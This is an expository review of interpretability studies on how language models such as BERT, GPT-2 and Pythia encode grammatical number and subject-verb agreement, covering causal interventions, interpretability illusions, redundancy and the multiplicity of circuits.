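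### Reversing the subject's number in BERT

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, intervened on up to eight directions at once. They found these directions in BERT much as Lasri and colleagues had, by training a series of linear probes for the subject's number and removing the direction each one used. They then reversed the vector's values along all these directions:

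h_new = h − α × (the part of h that lies along the number directions)

With α = 1, the number information disappears. With α = 2, each value keeps its size but changes sign, so 0.5 becomes −0.5. The main results use eight directions and α = 5, which turns 0.5 into −2.

The test sentences had a relative clause between subject and verb, as in "The author that the teachers admire is happy", with "is" blanked out. Before the intervention, BERT chose the right verb form in 91.7 percent of cases. When Hao and Linzen reversed number at every position in layer 8, it chose the wrong form in 84.6 percent of cases. Only destroying the number information would have lowered accuracy to about 50 percent. Changing layer 8 at the subject alone lowered accuracy to 57.5 percent, so the information was already spread over several positions by that layer.

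How far the number information spread depended on the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" indicates whether the main verb should be "is" or "are". Reversing number at that word, anywhere from the embeddings to layer 6, brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also agrees with "author". Reversing number at "author" had no effect there, and neither did reversing it at both words. An experiment on one word can therefore miss information that the model also keeps elsewhere.

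In layers 10 to 12, directions learned at the subject had no effect, but directions learned at the main verb's position did. Reversing these at the verb's position in layer 12 lowered accuracy to 7.6 percent. Results were similar for 25 BERT models trained from different starting weights.

Hao and Linzen conclude that this linear code determines the verb. The reversal is much stronger evidence than a drop to chance, but part of the effect comes from using α = 5, which makes the reversed values four times as large as the originals. Smaller settings of α gave the same pattern with weaker effects. Swapping in the values from the other sentence in a minimal pair would show how much the code affects the verb when the values are their natural size.

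They also checked for side effects by changing the same directions at words other than nouns and verbs. BERT's predictions of those words did not get worse, while changing eight random directions made its perplexity about 53 times as high. The number directions therefore matter little at words without number, but this result does not show whether reversing number at a noun also disturbs predictions unrelated to the verb.

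### A direction that opens an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a swap can succeed along a direction that plays no part in a network's normal computation. Their toy network has three hidden units and outputs 2 × h₂ + h₃. Here, −1 stands for singular and 1 for plural.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
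| Plural | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Singular, after the swap | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Only the third unit, h₃, carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is 0 for every input. The swap uses the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which mixes the first two units. It takes the difference between singular and plural from the first unit and adds half of it to the second, which changes the output even though the third unit keeps its singular value.

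Many such mixtures are possible in the MLP blocks of transformers. In GPT-2 small, each block turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues tested for the problem with sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". They used DAS to find a direction that carries the order of the names, and replaced its value with the value from the same sentence with "John and Mary" instead. The second column shows how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared, so a value above 100 percent means that the model then preferred the wrong name on average.

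| What they swapped | Preference lost | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in MLP block 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without its ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP block made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but swapping one direction inside it removed almost half of the model's preference for that name. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself eliminated most of this effect, as in the toy network. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test. Makelov and colleagues therefore call the effect of the MLP direction an illusion. They do not reject the method, but argue that it is safer to use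 in the residual stream.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, accept that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They argue that later weights remove some of the natural variation in activations, so even a direction the model really uses can have a part that has no effect.

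Their example is h₃ in the toy network. When they remove the part of its direction that cannot affect the output, the swap keeps only 20 percent of its effect. By this test, h₃ would be an illusion too, even though it is the one unit that carries the signal.

The 20 percent figure depends on the vector's length. Removing part of the direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues use the shortened vector. Rescaling it to length 1, as the formula for the swap requires, restores the full effect. But the same is true of the misleading direction, so the test cannot distinguish the two in this network. Their broader point that the test can mislead therefore holds. The test may be more informative in a real MLP block, which has hundreds of outputs instead of one.

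Wu and colleagues also regard the 4.2 percent of reversed answers as finding nothing, since their own studies often reach much higher rates. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a task, so a component that removes almost half of the preference is important even if it rarely reverses the answer alone. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may not work for other facts, and recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

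They also see a hidden pathway as an interesting discovery about the network. It may be, but researchers studying agreement usually want to know how the model chooses a verb in ordinary sentences, and a pathway that is inactive on those sentences does not explain that. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between the misleading direction and the real one is partly arbitrary in the toy network, because rotating the hidden units makes the misleading direction look like the real one. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, so the distinction is less arbitrary. CausalGym and Hao and Linzen both intervened on the vector passed between layers, which is safer, but the very large DAS scores show that some risk remains.

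### Features learned without labels

DAS and probes need labelled examples of the property in question. A sparse autoencoder, like those that Brinkmann and colleagues trained, needs only unlabelled activations. It first computes a strength for each feature, then rebuilds the original vector:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Here x is the model's activation vector, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is the direction that feature i adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts eᵢ, bᵢ, dᵢ and c to reduce the reconstruction error. It also penalises large or numerous strengths, so only a few features are active at a time.

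For the two neurons in the invented example, the directions could be (0.5, 0.5) for plural, (−0.5, −0.5) for singular, (2.5, −2.5) for a person and (−2.5, 2.5) for a thing. "Boys" is then plural plus person, or (3, −2). These four features separate number from the distinction between person and thing, which the neurons mix, but training may not find them. One feature for each of the four nouns would also rebuild every vector, with only one feature active at a time instead of two.

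Researchers can ablate or swap a feature's strength just as they can a neuron's activation, and build circuits from features in the same way. According to Yao and colleagues, Marks and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to identify circuits of fewer than 250 nodes for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b. Marks and colleagues evaluated the circuits for faithfulness and completeness.

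A circuit of fewer than 250 nodes is small, but each feature can read from and write to every activation in a vector, so the number of features is a poor guide to how many neurons take part. The features also reconstruct the activations imperfectly, so information about grammatical number can be lost before the search for a circuit begins. Arora, Wu and colleagues later found that MLP neurons in Llama can give circuits just as small, which weakens the case that features are the only way to get a compact account of agreement.

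### Filler-gap sentences

In "I know who the uncle grabbed food in front of", "who" stands for the missing object of "in front of". Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place the gap. With "that" instead of "who", the sentence needs an object such as "him". The dependency between filler and gap can span many words, as agreement can, but the model has to predict whether a phrase is missing rather than choose between two forms of a verb.

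CausalGym includes six tasks of this kind. On the example above, Pythia-1b was right in 89 percent of cases. DAS scored 11.82 with a selectivity of 3.51, while the probe, a simpler method, scored 6.23 but was again more selective, at 5.94. Swapping a direction can therefore control this behaviour too. On "The fact that the brother said who the friend trusted", which should continue with "was", DAS scored 8.69, but its selectivity was only 0.86, so almost all of its apparent success could come from its ability to produce arbitrary outputs. With four levels of embedded clauses, the model was right in only 54 percent of cases, so there was little behaviour to explain.

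Arora and colleagues also traced one of these dependencies through Pythia-1b's training. At step 2,000, swaps had an effect at the filler, at the first "the" after it, and at the last word. After step 10,000, swaps at the main verb also had an effect. The model seems to pass the information through more intermediate positions as training continues.

These experiments used a separately learned direction for each task, so they cannot show whether questions, relative clauses and other filler-gap constructions share a mechanism. Kryvosheieva and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Boguraev and colleagues that extended causal interventions beyond agreement to characterise mechanisms shared across such constructions. The transfer test that Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues later applied across languages would be a strict test of sharing here too. If a direction learned on one construction changes only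 the predictions that depend on a gap in another, the two constructions share more than a set of active neurons.

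## What an effect on agreement shows about a unit

A unit, whether a neuron or a direction, may contribute to agreement even if intervening on it leaves the verb unchanged, because the model may hold a second copy of the information. If the verb does change, the unit may still not be specific to agreement, because almost every prediction may depend on it. Even a real effect on agreement leaves open whether the unit has anything to do with syntax, and whether another set of units would explain the behaviour equally well.

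### When a unit that matters shows no effect

Suppose two units each have a value of 1 when the subject is plural and 0 when it is singular. A later unit adds the two values, capping the sum at 1, and its output favours a plural verb.

| Sentence | Change | Unit A | Unit B | Plural signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The keys | A set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The keys | B set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
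| The keys | both set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The key | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The key | A set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On "The keys", removing either unit has no effect because the other is enough to produce the plural signal. Replacing either unit's value with its value from "The key" has no effect either, since that value is 0, the same as if the unit were removed. But on "The key", raising unit A alone produces the full plural signal.

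Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates the problem with an example from philosophy. Two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. If we take away one rock at a time, the bottle still breaks, so neither rock appears to matter. Mueller therefore recommends raising a unit's activation where it is normally low, as well as ablating it where it is high. Mueller reports that no one had yet found this kind of simultaneous redundancy in large language models. The effects of several components usually add up, so each one still has a measurable effect.

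Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found redundant information about syntax in BERT. They estimated how much information a word's vector holds about the word's depth in the parse tree, a diagram of how a sentence's phrases fit together. In layer 4, the first half of the vector held about 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the second half held 2.6. If the halves held different information, the whole vector would hold about 4.8 nats, but it held only 2.7.

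Such duplication can mislead an intervention that relies on a probe. If the probe reads one copy and the model uses the other, changing the first copy does not change the output. Tucker and colleagues hid a random part of the vector at each step of the probe's training, so that the probe had to learn from every copy. They then used gradients to push BERT's vectors towards a different parse of the same sentence. With ordinary depth probes, this had little or no effect on BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. The effect was much larger when they hid 40 percent of the vector during training. The method also revealed effects in some fine-tuned models where earlier probes had found none. Part of the gain may come from changing more of the vector, and random pushes of the same size could test this.

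Other components can also compensate for an ablated one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model while it completed factual statements. They replaced the layer's output at the last word with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer added to the score of the model's top answer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses made up for about 70 percent of the loss, so ablating a layer that adds 2 to the score would lower it by only about 0.6.

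That figure is for facts and whole layers, so it does not apply to single units for agreement. But the five neurons that oppose agreement in Pythia-1b could act like the late MLP blocks. If their activity depends on the number signal from head L13 H7, ablating the head also weakens their effect against agreement, and the measured effect understates the head's contribution. Holding the five neurons at their original values during the ablation would show the size of this understatement.

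Layers also counteract each other without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's addition tended to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Interventions confirmed that the strength of a layer's correction depends on what the previous layer contributed. GPT-2, the main model in the mediation study of agreement, did not show this pattern.

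*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in GPT-2 where effects appear only when connections between components are cut in combination. The task was to choose the right name in sentences about two people. Cutting any one of three connections left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, while cutting any two lowered it to about 31 percent. A search that cut one connection at a time would have missed all three. The connections are not simply backups for one another, because they form a chain from the input through the first MLP block and an attention head to the output. One cut already breaks that chain, so the second must lower accuracy through other routes.

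A finding of no effect is more convincing when researchers have also raised the unit's activation and ablated the unit together with its likely duplicates. When Lakretz and colleagues ablated their ten short-range units together, they found an effect that they had not seen when ablating the units one at a time.

### When a large effect is not specific to agreement

An ablation can harm agreement because it harms almost everything, and a comparison with random units does not rule this out. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, showed this with questions about capital cities. In Qwen3-0.6B, zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the margin of the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other questions barely changed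 the margin, because those values were nearly the same every time. A typical neuron had a magnitude of about 2.5 and deviated from its average by only 0.12. The model needs these neurons to answer, but they seem to carry no information about the specific city.

Among the agreement studies, the ablations by Kryvosheieva and colleagues are especially open to this objection. Swapping values within minimal pairs would answer it.

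Even a successful swap doesn't show that a unit serves only agreement, since the unit may affect many properties of the next word. To measure how specific an effect is, Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, changed neurons in multilingual BERT and examined which word the model produced in place of the original. In an intervention on tense, "made" instead of "makes" counts as a specific error because only the tense has changed, while "prepared" does not because it is a different verb.

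For Spanish gender, shifting 50 neurons in layer 2 of BERT towards their average for the other gender made the model get 49 percent of the words wrong. In about three quarters of these errors, BERT produced the right word in the wrong gender. Setting the same neurons to zero caused errors on only 1 percent of words, and none of these errors were of that kind. When most of the vector was set to zero, BERT mainly produced meaningless punctuation.

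The shifts were very large, with the highest-ranked neuron moved by eight times the difference between the two averages. The results therefore show what effect the neurons can have, not the effect they have at their natural strength. BERT's input also included the original words, so the model did not have to infer their form from the rest of the sentence.

Antverg and Belinkov also used this method to compare the information that neurons encode with what the model uses. One probe was best at picking small sets of neurons that revealed a grammatical property, but interventions on its neurons were the least effective. For Spanish number in layer 12, the rate of specific errors levelled off at 16 percent with 140 of that probe's neurons. It reached 40 percent with only 80 neurons ranked by the difference between their singular and plural averages.

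A study of agreement could report a similar figure by counting how often an intervention on "The boy near the car" changes the model's top word from "greets" to "greet", and how often the top word changes to something unrelated. Comparing only the two verb forms hides changes to unrelated words.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined agreement between determiners and nouns in BERT. Using a gradient-based search, they found one MLP neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron made words such as "several" and "both" less probable and most singular modifiers more probable. But zeroing the neurons reversed BERT's choice of determiner in at most 5.2 percent of cases. BERT may have the same information elsewhere, or zeroing may only weaken a strong preference without reversing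 it.

Zeroing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less probable, although that word can precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words often occur together rather than a rule of grammar. The result might also be explained by the neuron signaling that a noun is plural, since removing that signal should lower the probability of any word that usually precedes plural nouns, including "scattered". Controls for common word pairs, like those in the five-language study, could help decide between these explanations.

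Niu and colleagues also report an effect tied to a single noun. They edited the weights of GPT-2 XL so that "The authors near the taxi drivers" would continue with "is". The edited model also wrote "is" after "The authors near the dancers", but it still wrote "are" after "The pilots near the dancers". Researchers therefore need to test an intervention on subject nouns they did not use to find it, as Yao and colleagues did with 13 new nouns.

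The best evidence that a unit has a specific role in agreement would come from swapping its activation between the sentences of a minimal pair and finding that the predicted verb form changes but unrelated predictions do not. Measuring the effect on pronouns and determiners as well would show whether the unit is used specifically for subject-verb agreement or carries the noun's number for every purpose. Ablation studies can compare the result with a control ablation that does a similar amount of general damage to the model, as Kong and colleagues did.

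### Carrying a number or finding the subject

To choose "greets" after "The boy near the cars", a model has to store the information that "boy" is singular and use the number of "boy" rather than that of "cars". A unit can store a noun's number without representing any syntax. In the English LSTM, units 776 and 988 store the number. Unit 1150 may control which noun's number their gates admit, but the evidence for this is indirect.

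A test of unit 1150 has to measure the verb itself. Showing that the unit changes a gate, and separately that the gate affects the verb, would not be enough, because the unit may still make no difference to the verb. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a falling boulder, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

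Swapping a singular subject for a plural one cannot reveal a unit that only marks which noun is the subject. "The boy near the cars" and "The boys near the cars" have the same structure, so the unit would have the same value in both. To find it, researchers need sentences that change which noun is the subject of the next verb while keeping the nouns in the same order. For example, the next verb belongs to "boy" after "The boy that liked the guards" but to "guards" after "The boy that the guards".

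The second structure also has a version with the grammatical numbers of the nouns reversed, "The boys that the guard", where the next verb should be singular. The table shows what should happen if a unit at the last word of "The boy that liked the guards" takes its value from either of these openings.

| What the unit represents | Value from "The boy that the guards" | Value from "The boys that the guard" |
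|---|---|---|
| Number of the first noun | no change | favours plural |
| Number of the last noun | no change | favours singular |
| Number that the next verb needs | favours plural | no change |
| Which noun is the next verb's subject | favours plural | favours plural |

Only a unit that identifies the subject should favour the plural in both cases, because both values would direct the model to the second noun, "guards".

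Tucker and colleagues came close to such a test with sentences like "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", where BERT had to fill in the verb. If the man saw only the girl, the verb's subject is "the dog" and the verb should be "was". If he saw that both were tall, the subject is "the girl and the dog" and the verb should be "were". The other words are the same in both readings. Pushing BERT's vectors towards the second reading made plural verbs more probable than pushing them towards the first, so the model's representation of sentence structure affects agreement.

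The push changed whole vectors, so it does not show which units are responsible. It may also have changed number directly, because nouns joined by "and" usually take a plural verb. Sentences with "the girls and the dogs" would be a control. They need a plural verb on either reading, so a push towards the first reading should not favour the singular.

The circuit in Pythia-1b also works when a phrase such as "At the office" precedes the subject, so it does not just follow the first noun. But the circuit does not show what makes head L13 H7 pick up the number of "guard" rather than "doctors". RelP, which ranked the neurons, would have missed any that direct the head's attention. Intervening on the attention weights, using pairs of sentences that differ in structure, could help find this missing part of the circuit.

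### When several circuits pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained a tiny network to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With two hidden layers of three units each, it was small enough for them to test every possible subnetwork. They found 85 that did the task perfectly on their own.

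They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in these subnetworks as a logical operation, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per subnetwork. The task is to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, and different steps can give the same answers. One procedure checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is not, or the second is 1 and the first is not.

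Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate procedures and searching for units whose values they could swap with exactly the results each procedure predicts. They found such units for both procedures, with 159 different assignments to units in total. When they widened the hidden layers of similar networks from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced this number.

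Chen and colleagues found very different circuits for the same task in GPT-2, although one might hope that a model that learns many tasks leaves less room for alternatives. They trained a mask to find a small set of connections that could do the task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. For agreement between determiners and nouns, two circuits reached 100 and 96.2 percent accuracy but shared only 5.8 percent of their combined connections. For number agreement in pronouns such as "themselves", 20 circuits had only 10 connections in common, out of 4,890 that appeared in at least one.

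Some of these circuits may be products of the search rather than ones the model normally uses. Training a mask can reveal working subnetworks even in random networks, and this search rewarded little besides the right answer. Chen and colleagues also ran a different method on the sentences about two people. When they required circuits to match the full model's probabilities for all words, the lowest overlap between any two circuits rose from 6 to 34 percent, so a stricter test leaves fewer alternatives.

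Circuits with different connections may also perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. In the largest model, three extractions from the same kind of input shared only 21 to 27 percent of their connections, yet circuits performed almost equally well on one another's test data. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most conditions were enough to achieve at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

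A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave the same pattern in all five models. To check their method, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules. The parts specific to one rule's circuit did not help with the other rule, so the method can detect a difference. For agreement, however, they tested only whether performance carried over, and two different computations could both produce the right verb. The alternative circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable when tested for function.

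Another reply is that an explanation does not have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues note that it may be enough for an explanation to let us predict or control the model, and several explanations can do this at once. By that standard, units 79 and 776 are a good explanation of agreement in the English LSTM, even if the model normally produces agreement in another way.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that anyone who believes a network has one true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. Preferring the simplest explanation does not always help. In one of the paper's examples, two explanations tie for simplest because a symmetry of the model turns each into the other.

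Researchers can at least find out how many neurons in a particular set are necessary. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons on two-step questions, including a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". Giving the neurons their values from a simpler question, whose answer is "Simba", usually changed the answer to "Simba". The full set was rarely necessary. It reversed the model's preference on 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B and 8 in Gemma-3-1B. On 3 of the 10 and 7 of the 8, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse it too. The neurons' effects mostly added up, as Mueller expected, but the method selected neurons largely by their individual effects, so it could have missed truly redundant ones.

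The same test would take less than ten minutes on the eight later neurons of the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b, since they have only 256 subsets and each would take one to two seconds. Repeating the test on individual sentences would also help. Li and Subramani found that circuits of MLP neurons are not consistent across examples of the same task, so a set chosen for its average effect may poorly describe how the model processes some sentences.

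To support the claim that a circuit is the explanation, researchers could repeat the search with a penalty for reusing connections or neurons. They could then look for sentences on which the resulting circuits predict different verbs, much as Lakretz and colleagues used nested clauses to test their account of the Italian LSTM.
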